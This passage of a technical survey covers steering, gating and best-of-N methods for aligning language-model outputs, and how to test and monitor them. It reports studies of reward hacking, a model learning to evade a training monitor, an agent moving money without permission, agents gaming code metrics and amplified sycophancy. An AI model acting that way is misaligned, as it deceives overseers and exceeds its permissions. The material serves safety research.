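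*Don't Ask* (2026) measured this effect in a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model that rated itself on a numerical scale. In replayed conversations, adding a probe's direction only while the model processed its own earlier response moved the probe's score for that response by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the model's rating. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect on the rating, so most of that effect came from steering at these later tokens.

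A constant push leaves the ranking of states unchanged but can raise all their scores above a fixed threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that thresholds aren't comparable between familiar and shifted data. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports a more favourable result from two economic games. As steering changed the model's choices, the probe's average score changed with them, and the scores for different choices stayed clearly separated. The change in the average is weak evidence because steering along the probe's direction necessarily moves the score, but the separation suggests that the ranking can survive steering.

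A push may also achieve less than the probe predicts. For the directions tested in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a unit push had an estimated effect of a few percent of what the probe's coefficient implied. At 4%, a program that aimed to gain 1 point would gain 0.04. One reason, explained in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), is that a good probe gives more weight to coordinates that vary little within each class. Suppose the averages of good and bad answers differ by (2, 1), and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.1. The best linear probe then has weights of 0.5 and 10, so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, although the averages differ more in the first.

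*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including a probe's weights and the gradient of its score. None consistently raised the success rate on new questions. A small adapter trained by reinforcement learning raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, so they could have missed modest gains.

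### How far steered states are from ordinary ones

Value functions are usually nonlinear, so no single formula can subtract the effect of steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the states of a steered model. Text can produce only a countable set of states, because each sequence of tokens gives one state per position. A shift in a space with thousands of continuous coordinates will practically never land on one of those states. Even if a developer chose a vector that matched another prompt's state at one token, the states would almost surely differ at the next.

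The theorem alone doesn't show that a value function will fail. Every new unsteered prompt also produces states that were absent from the training data, and the value function handles them because they resemble states in that data. Whether it can handle steered states depends on how closely they resemble unsteered ones, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

Their experiments suggest that the gap is large. Using three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, they tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one that reproduced a given state. This recovered whole prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token on steered states, for every model and prompt. The closest token was usually still the original one, even under strong steering, so steering had moved the states without making them resemble those of different text.

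In another test, a Llama model complied with harmful requests both when it was steered and when its prompt contained up to 64 examples of harmful answers. As the number of examples grew, the prompted model's internal states moved further from the steered model's. A value function that recognises ordinary compliance might therefore miss compliance caused by steering, though Mishra and colleagues did not test an evaluator.

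Two other results support this. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found that linear probes could tell steered states from unsteered ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and that their accuracy rose with the strength of steering. The steering procedure kept the length of the states constant, so the probes must have detected a change in their direction. The most direct evidence of value error comes from reinforcement learning outside language. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one way of following a value function's gradient found actions with higher estimated values than any other method, but the agent performed poorly. Those actions were also the least similar to the training data.

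A program can avoid some of this error by scoring states that steering hasn't changed. Steered text consists of ordinary tokens, so running the model over it again without steering produces the kind of states the value function was trained on. This second pass takes more computation and needs its own KV cache. If the vectors act only at the last layer, the program can instead read the state before adding the vector, because that state depends only on the text. With both methods, the value function still predicts how the unsteered model would finish the answer.

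### What refitting would fix

A developer can also retrain the value function on steered states. How much this helps depends on how much the pushes vary. Suppose a coordinate $c$ equals the final score $z$ plus the push $u$, and the push has no effect on the score. If every training state received a push of 5, the regression gives $z = c - 5$. The value function now predicts the correct scores for these states, but it still predicts that raising $c$ will raise the score, so its gradient points in the same useless direction.

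If the pushes vary at random with variance 4 and the score has variance 1, the slope falls to $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so the gradient along $c$ is only a fifth as large. If the network also receives $u$ as an input, it can learn $z = c - u$ exactly. The training set should therefore include several steering strengths, including zero, and record which strength produced each state.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives some support for recording the push. It compared probes that read a single steered state with SteerBoost, a predictor that uses the differences between steered and unsteered states. With the best choice of token and layer, the probes did about as well as SteerBoost on concepts from the training data, but they fell much further behind on new concepts.

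Refitting the value function doesn't correct the evaluator that supplies its labels. If the evaluator overrates flattery, a perfectly refitted value function will predict those inflated scores more accurately. Steering with the new function also leads to new states, so the developer may have to refit repeatedly. *CoRe* (2026) describes a related problem in training video generators against a reward model that reads their internal representations. With the reward model frozen, its score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 training steps, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. *CoRe* proposes updating the reward model along with the generator.

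### Why a high pass rate can mean little

Once a program has used a score to select text, that score is no longer independent evidence about the text. Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The program generates a new answer whenever one fails, up to a limit, and returns the last one if none passes. The table compares two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
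| Good answers without a gate | 60% | 5% |
| First draws that pass | 62% | 23.5% |
| Draws allowed | 3 | 11 |
| Returned answers that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Returned answers that are good | 83% | 18% |

Both systems could have a 95% pass rate, even though one returns mostly good answers and the other mostly bad ones. If a share $p$ of draws pass and the program allows $k$ draws, the final pass rate is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A developer can bring this rate as close to 100% as they like by allowing more draws.

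The first draws are still informative, because the gate hasn't acted on them yet. If a share $g$ of them are good, their pass rate is $0.2 + 0.7g$. If the evaluator's error rates are known, solving for $g$ gives 60% for Model A and 5% for Model B. When a gate works segment by segment, only the first draw of the first segment is unselected, so the developer needs to run some prompts without the gate.

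A held-out evaluator helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first evaluator but errs independently. Of the answers that passed the gate, it would pass 81% of Model A's and 33% of Model B's. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first evaluator, it would pass all of them.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show that several evaluators can share a weakness. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, rewarding it when an evaluator gave a high probability to "Yes" as the reply when asked whether the model's answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed in longer runs while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with stock assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't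 prevent the collapse. Giving the evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented it. Unlike steering, this training changed the model's weights, but the result is still a reason not to count an extra evaluator inside the generation loop as an independent check.

### Acting on a warning without losing the monitor

A separate monitor's scores keep their value as evidence because they never affect the text. One objection is that a monitor is useful only if its warnings lead to some action, since a system that detects harmful text and returns it anyway has gained little from the detection.

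The objection is right, but what the program does with a rejected answer makes a large difference. Suppose Model B returns a fixed refusal whenever the evaluator rejects an answer. Per 100 prompts, users then see 19 bad answers, about 5 good ones, and refusals for the rest. If the program instead redraws up to 11 times, users see 82 bad answers, because each redraw is another chance for the evaluator to pass a bad one. Redrawing is easier to defend for Model A, where it raises the number of good answers from 54 to 83 and the number of bad ones from 8 to 17.

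A developer can therefore let one evaluator trigger redraws and reserve another for stopping answers, alerting staff and measuring quality. The second evaluator slowly loses its independence too if the developer keeps adjusting the system until that evaluator rarely gives warnings. Training creates a further risk, because a model penalised by a monitor can learn to evade it, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

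### When the loop runs across turns

In a conversation, an accepted answer becomes part of the next prompt. If the gate selects a flattering first answer, the model writes its second answer from a prompt that includes the flattery, and the evaluator scores the two together. *Pref-CTRL* does not cover this case because its tests used only single-turn prompts.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows that in loops of this kind, a model with fixed weights can pursue a goal more aggressively as it sees the results of its earlier outputs, and cause side effects. The paper describes two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model revises its text after feedback. For example, a model rewrote its posts to attract more engagement on Twitter, and the posts also became more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes its course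 of action. An agent that lacked the funds to pay a bill, for instance, moved money from another account without permission.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used a setup closer to a preference loop, in which one model wrote essays, judged them under a second prompt, and then revised them in the same context window. Human annotators scored the essays by the same criteria, and the paper defined reward hacking as a divergence between their scores and the model's. Because the same model wrote and judged the essays, it was likely to miss the same flaws in both roles.

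Later evidence comes from agents scored on performance rather than preference. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues of agents that repeatedly revise code using feedback from running it. The agents improved the metric they were given without improving performance on the real task in 73.8% of experiments on code for graphics processors and 46.8% of those on algorithm problems. A second, more realistic test can reveal this problem in code, but detecting it in open-ended writing takes human readers or another evaluator.

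### Steered text as training data

Developers may also save steered answers and use them for training. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), for example, studies steered text as training data for safety detectors. If a new model learns to write like the steered answers, it will reproduce the evaluator's errors even after the developer switches the evaluator off.

Repeated selection compounds these errors. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers were worthless but outscored all others, best-of-16 returned one of them 15% of the time. If the developer then trains the model until it imitates these selections perfectly, 15% of its ordinary answers are worthless, and a second round of best-of-16 returns one 92% of the time. Two rounds at $N = 16$ have the same effect as one round at $N = 256$.

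Steering vectors can pass into the weights of a model trained on steered text, even when the text shows no sign of them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used steered models to write text, then trained copies of the original model on it. The copies learned to imitate the steering vector, even when it was random, although a recognisable trait appeared only if the vector had a meaningful effect on the model's behaviour. In one test, the steered model wrote only number sequences and the researchers removed any that referred to the trait, but the copy still acquired it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also found that student models imitate their teacher's vector, and that the layer at which it acted can be identified from the data.

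Removing visibly flawed answers may therefore leave the effect of a flawed vector in place. If the copy fully absorbs a vector and the developer then applies it again at the same strength, the total strength doubles, which could put it well outside the narrow useful range.

Blank and colleagues mostly trained small add-on matrices (LoRA), and the imitation was weaker and less consistent when they trained all the weights. Hidden traits also transferred much less reliably between different models. The main tests used constant vectors, so they don't show what a student would learn from vectors that change with the score at every token.

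Training on steered text also makes the value function outdated. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the hidden states for the same prompt and answer differed significantly between stages of a model's training. A value function or probe fitted before the update therefore needs refitting, even if the developer applies no steering.

### Rewarding length, confidence and agreement

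The errors that enter the text this way are partly predictable. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five evaluators, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 ranking. To test for length bias, they compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with concise correct answers (171 words on average) and with wordier versions of those correct answers (477 words). An older evaluator based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answers over the wrong ones, but it often preferred the wordy correct ones. Several newer evaluators penalised wordiness instead, apparently because their developers had tried to remove a bias towards longer answers.

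The bias against hedging was more consistent. When Fein and colleagues put a hedge before the correct answer, the evaluators' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five evaluators also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one.

A bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to remove. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that another model expressed when guided by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The fitted model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The developers could force that weight to be zero or negative because sycophancy was a separate item in the model's rubric, but an ordinary evaluator has no such item to adjust.

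Fein and colleagues instead look for a direction $p$ in the evaluator's hidden states that represents a bias, and remove it before computing the score:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\, p$$

This reduced the biases linked to length, hedging and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly for sycophancy and for preference for a particular model's style, which a single direction doesn't capture well. A correction can also create a new problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two earlier corrections for length that reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

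These results describe how evaluators score finished answers. None of them measures bias when the scores are used to redraw or steer text as the model writes it. The closest work is *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), whose theory covers best-of-N. Selection amplifies sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 30% of all answers flatter the user, but 60% of those scoring in the top tenth do. Best-of-16 then returns a flattering answer about 54% of the time.

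When the evaluator accepts or rejects text as the model writes, its bias against hedging could take effect before the model has stated its answer. Suppose 40% of openings contain a hedge, which lowers their score to 1 point below the threshold, and the rest score exactly at the threshold. Under the CARDS rule with $\beta = 0.7$, a hedged opening passes 24% of the time, so only 14% of accepted openings contain a hedge. The model would sound more certain without being right more often. Length bias should matter less when the drafts being compared are the same length, but it can still influence whether the answer ends or continues.

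## Choosing and testing a method

The choice of method depends first on the developer's access to the model. Someone who can only send text to a model and get text back can't add a steering vector. A chat service that shows words as the model writes them can't generate 64 drafts before showing any text. The table compares the main methods for a 512-token answer.

| Method | Access | What the score has to be accurate about | Computation for 512 tokens | Delay before text appears | Typical failure |
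|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate (CARDS) | Text, and logits to place the cuts | Its level against a threshold at each position | About 3,300 drafted tokens and 160 evaluator calls | Until the first segment passes | Nothing passes, or a bad segment does |
| Fixed vector | Hidden states | The direction from bad examples to good ones | 512 tokens, plus one vector addition each | None | Spoils answers that were already good |
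| Value-function steering (Pref-CTRL) | Hidden states and the value function's gradient | The direction in which quality rises | 512 tokens, plus the arithmetic of about 475 more | None, but each token takes longer | Reaches states where the estimate is wrong |
| Draft-to-draft steering (MISVO) | Hidden states, logits and text | Differences between complete answers | About 131,000 tokens for 256 drafts | Until the last batch is complete | Finds text that only the evaluator likes |
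| Answer-level exit (Speculative Rejection) | Text, and control over running drafts | The ranking of fragments | 10,240 tokens and 120 evaluator calls | Until the surviving drafts end | Drops answers that begin badly and end well |
| Best-of-20 | Text | The ranking of complete answers | 10,240 tokens and 20 evaluator calls | Until all drafts end | Picks an overrated answer |

The figure for CARDS assumes long answers need as many drafts per token as the 128-token answers in its tests. Layer-level exit isn't in the table because it reduces computation and normally uses no preference score.

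Counting only the drafted tokens can greatly understate how much computation a gate takes. If the evaluator rereads the whole answer so far at each of 160 calls, it processes about 40,000 tokens, twelve times as many as the model drafts. Keeping the evaluator's KV cache for the accepted text avoids most of this work.

Steering with fixed vectors adds almost no generation time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) timed three steering methods on Llama-3.3-70B with one prompt at a time. The unsteered model took 60.88 milliseconds per token, and all four conditions were within 0.67 milliseconds of each other. One steered version was faster than the unsteered model, so the differences are measurement noise. The test doesn't cover servers that process many requests at once.

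### How often the model already writes a good answer

A small sample of ordinary answers narrows the choice further. If a share $p$ of them is good, the number of drafts needed for a 95% chance of at least one good answer is

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 95% chance of at least one good answer, you need 9 independent drafts when 30% of answers are good, 29 at 10%, and 299 at 1%. At 512 tokens each, 299 drafts come to about 153,000 tokens, more than a MISVO run with 256 drafts. The evaluator also has to identify the good answer. If 1% of answers are good and the evaluator overrates 1% of the bad ones, a pool of 299 contains about three good answers and three overrated ones.

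Selection is a sensible first choice when at least one answer in ten is good. Steering is worth testing when fewer than one in a hundred is good.

### The direct comparisons

*Pref-CTRL* compares three of these options on HH-RLHF with Hermes-3-8B. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, in percent.

| Judge | Best-of-N | CAST | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
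| DeepSeek distilled into Llama-70B | 78.9 | 79.9 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 73.6 |

CAST, which adds a fixed vector when the prompt meets a condition, leads under two of the three judges, but only by 0.3 and 1.1 points over Pref-CTRL. If a judge's verdicts on the two methods differed for 15% of the 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.2 points, so neither lead is convincing. Under the DeepSeek judge, Pref-CTRL leads CAST by 4.4 points, which would be more than three standard errors.

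That lead is part of an odd split in the DeepSeek judge's scores. RE-Control and both versions of Pref-CTRL scored between 83.7% and 84.3%, while best-of-N, CAST and the DPO model scored between 78.7% and 79.9%. The other judges' scores show no such split. The DeepSeek judge may give higher scores for some effect that all value-function steering has on this model's text, or the two groups of answers may have gone through slightly different test procedures.

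The paper doesn't state how many drafts ($N$) its best-of-N result used, but even best-of-2 would take about twice as much arithmetic as Pref-CTRL if the evaluator is as large as the generator. The paper also doesn't give CAST's settings. The test conditions suit CAST because HH-RLHF contains many harmful requests and the judges are told to assess harmlessness as well as helpfulness and detail. CAST could do worse on ordinary questions.

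A second comparison covers gates and selection among complete answers. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tests several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter evaluator. Its own method, GGRO, uses the evaluator's gradient to choose a token to insert wherever the model is uncertain, then keeps the best of a few continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the HH-RLHF answers, which were at most 150 tokens long. The last column shows how often the model complied with harmful requests after an attacker had written the start of its answer.

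| Method | Minutes per 100 HH-RLHF answers | Gemini rating | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | | 8.03 | 54.0% |
| ARGS | 211.6 | 8.12 | 43.1% |
| CARDS | 92.4 | 8.41 | 35.6% |
| Rejection sampling of complete answers | 99.8 | 8.57 | 47.1% |
| Best-of-64 | 200.7 | 8.67 | 34.3% |
| GGRO | 252.2 | 8.75 | 26.2% |

Rejection sampling, which redraws complete answers, improved helpfulness more than CARDS but took 8% longer. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker evaluator, rejection sampling raised the rating by 0.47 and CARDS by 0.05. Under attack, CARDS did better than rejection sampling and blocked nearly as many attacks as best-of-64. A gate like CARDS may therefore be more useful for stopping bad continuations early than for improving ordinary answers.

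The running times depend on the software. Best-of-64 took two minutes per prompt to write at most 9,600 tokens, or 80 a second, so parallel generation would probably narrow the gap here too.

Neither paper compares gating, steering and early exit using equal amounts of computation. *Pref-CTRL* has no gate, GGRO's tests leave out selective steering of hidden states, and both omit Speculative Rejection. A fair comparison would use the same generator, evaluator and held-out judge for every method, and would test them all at several equal computing budgets. It would also need to compare them at equal running times, because Pref-CTRL writes one answer at a time while best-of-N can use many processors at once.

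### Prompting and fine-tuning

The developer should also test whether an instruction in the prompt is enough. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* by asking Gemma-2 models to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

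The table also shows how well each method detects a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
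| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. A developer who picks a direction because it predicts preference well could easily end up with one that steers poorly. Prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.7 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and above 1.07 with the 9-billion-parameter one, while ReFT-r1 stayed at or below 0.63 with both.

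Later work has improved steering without overturning this result. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors with the preference-based objective RePS on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. RePS substantially narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it. It did have one clear advantage, because the steering withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated an instruction to avoid a concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought sparse autoencoders close to the LoRA baseline by choosing features with labelled data, but LoRA was well behind prompting in the original test.

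AxBench measures whether a named concept appears, which is easy to ask for in a prompt. Preferences can be harder to describe, so prompting may have a smaller lead there. A developer can still easily build a prompting baseline by reading a sample of preferred and rejected answers, describing how they differ, and adding that description to the prompt.

Fine-tuning isn't always better either. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a value model to reweight next-token probabilities, but only at tokens where the language model was uncertain. In several settings, base Qwen3 models steered at as few as 20% of tokens matched or beat the versions their developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Combined with best-of-N, the method needed 3 to 6 times fewer passes through the language model for the same quality. The value model is as large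 as the language model, so the real saving is smaller if that count excludes passes through the value model.

### Choosing settings on separate prompts

Every method has a strength or threshold to tune, and reporting the best of many settings inflates the result. Suppose a developer tries 14 strengths on 200 prompts each, and all 14 have a true win rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 14 measured rates will be about 56% on average.

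The remedy is to choose the setting on one group of prompts and report its result on another. Wu and colleagues did this for AxBench. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, did the same and also held the layer and the position in the network constant. With Llama-7B-Chat, computing the vector as the average difference between good and bad hidden states beat three other methods on all seven behaviours they tested. On refusal, it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for using a classifier's weights. Every accuracy in their table is an even number, which is what 50 test questions would produce. If they used 50, the standard error is about 4 points at 90% and 7 points at 50%, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance.

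The text a vector comes from may matter as much as the formula. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) searched the same layers and strengths for each source of hidden states, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 22% for vectors from the last token of an answer that already showed the behaviour, without the prompt. Their explanation is that the hidden state just before an answer has to prepare the behaviour, whereas afterwards it may only record it.

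PALRS builds its vectors from answers without their questions, which resembles the weaker option. These tests covered emoji, named objects, moods and refusals, so a developer would have to check whether the result also holds for general preference. The success rates are also the highest found across the whole grid.

### Measuring the result

The main measure should be a direct comparison between steered and unsteered answers to the same new prompts. A held-out evaluator reads each pair in both orders, and a tie counts as half a win. With $n$ prompts, the standard error of a win rate $w$ is

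$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error of the win rate is 1.6 points, and the 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%, the developer needs about 780 prompts. For a true win rate of 52%, the developer needs about 4,900.

Hu and colleagues describe their judge as independent of the model that supplied their training scores, but both models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and could share mistakes. A judge from a different developer, trained on different preference data, is safer.

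Win rate can also hide serious losses. If steering improves 60 answers in 100 by 1 point each and worsens the other 40 by 5 points each, it wins 60% of the time while average quality falls by 1.4 points. The choice of measure also affects which method looks best, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that some earlier methods are suboptimal when the goal is win rate. The developer should report both win rate and average quality, and read the answers that lost by the most.

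Having people rate a sample of the pairs shows how far to trust the judge. In an invented example, the judge picks the steered answer in 58% of 5,000 pairs. On a random 300 of those pairs, people pick the steered answer 53% of the time and the judge picks it 59% of the time. The judge's rate on the sample is 6 points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 6 points from 58% gives a corrected win rate of 52%.

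If people and the judge disagree on 10% of pairs, correcting the 5,000 automatic verdicts with the 300 human ones gives a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the human verdicts alone. If they disagree on 25%, the corrected estimate is no more precise than the human verdicts alone.

### Controls

Extra computation or any disturbance to the model can improve results by itself, so the test needs versions of the loop without the useful signal.

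- **Random gate.** It redraws the same share of segments as the real gate but picks them by chance. Its answers should match the unsteered model's in quality, because each replacement comes from the same distribution. A difference points to a fault in the program, which would have been a useful check on the unexplained low scores in the CARDS tests.
- **Random trigger.** For selective steering, the program applies the vector at random tokens, as often as the detector would. Hu and colleagues ran this control for their own method and found that choosing tokens by the model's uncertainty worked best among the rules they tried.
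- **Random vector.** It has the same length as the real vector and acts at the same layer. A random direction may barely change the next-token probabilities, so a second version should match the real vector's KL divergence instead.
- **Best-of-N at equal cost.** By tokens written, this means best-of-6 for CARDS and best-of-20 for the Speculative Rejection example. By time, it means about best-of-512 for MISVO with 256 drafts. The developer should also include best-of-N at its own best $N$, which HedgeTune can find.

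As a control, GGRO's tests included a version of the program that drew its candidate segments from the model without using the evaluator's gradient. Successful attacks rose from 26.0% to 38.0%, while accuracy on two sets of reasoning questions fell by only 2.0 and 1.1 points. The gradient therefore mattered much more for blocking attacks than for reasoning accuracy.

### Strength and side effects

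The developer should test the whole range of strengths or thresholds, including zero, and record how often the loop acts at each. For GGRO, a higher uncertainty threshold means fewer inserted tokens. On 100 harmful prompts the results were:

| Threshold | Inserted tokens | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Below 1.5, the extra insertions gained almost nothing. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each rate is 4 to 5 points, so it is uncertain exactly where protection drops.

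For steering vectors, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a quick check that needs no generated text. They take a matched pair of answers to a prompt, one with the wanted quality ($A_p$) and one without it ($A_n$), and compute two numbers from the model's probabilities:

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P(A_p) + P(A_n)}{1 - P(A_p) - P(A_n)}$$

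Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the two answers from 2% and 6% to 0.9% and 0.1%. Preference rises from −1.1 to 2.2, but utility falls from −2.4 to −4.6 because the model is now less likely to write either answer. In tests with Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger, while preference eventually levelled off. The same pattern appeared with LoRA and with direct changes to the weights. Utility can also fall because the model has switched to a third, equally good answer, so this check can narrow the range of strengths to try but can't replace reading the text.

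At each strength that remains, the developer should measure several side effects:

- **KL divergence.** For steering, the program can measure it directly on steered text. A gate's final distribution is harder to compute, but a limit on redraws also limits the divergence. Choosing the best of 4 drafts for each of 8 segments can't exceed $8 \log 4 = 11.1$.
- **Diversity.** Repetition within an answer shows whether the text has collapsed. Comparing several answers to the same prompt shows whether they have all become alike, which the first measure can miss.
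- **General ability.** Mathematics, factual questions and instruction-following show what steering damages outside its target. In AxBench, every increase in strength lowered the instruction-following score for every steering method.
- **Where the loop acts.** Logs should record redraws, triggers and fallbacks for each type of prompt. A gate that acts on 5% of prompts overall might act on 60% of medical questions, and the average win rate would hardly show the effect.

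### Running the loop in a service

The published tests used open models and benchmark prompts, so a developer needs to measure results on their own service's traffic. The service's documentation should state the evaluator and its version, the setting in use, and the share of answers that steering changes. The developer should also keep generating unsteered answers to a small random sample of prompts, as a baseline for checking the effect of steering when the model, the users or the evaluator changes.

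Before launch, while nobody has a result to defend, developers should set the rule for switching the loop off. The rule has to account for repeated checks, which raise the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests a harmless loop at the 5% significance level every week for 12 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

Suppose the service instead compares 500 new pairs a week and wants a total false-alarm rate of at most 5% over those 12 weeks. Each check can then have a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, so the service would switch the loop off if the steered answers won less than 44.1% of the time. A loop whose true win rate had dropped to 40% would have a 97% chance of failing each weekly check. At a true rate of 45%, it would have only about a one-in-three chance of failing each check, but would almost certainly fail at least one of the 12.

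This rule only detects harm, so a loop with no benefit would usually pass. The launch test should require evidence of a benefit, such as a win rate above 52.6% on 1,000 new prompts. A useless loop would reach that rate only 5% of the time. If the loop exists to block harmful text, switching it off can be dangerous, so the service should return to an earlier tested version or a fixed refusal instead of the unsteered model.
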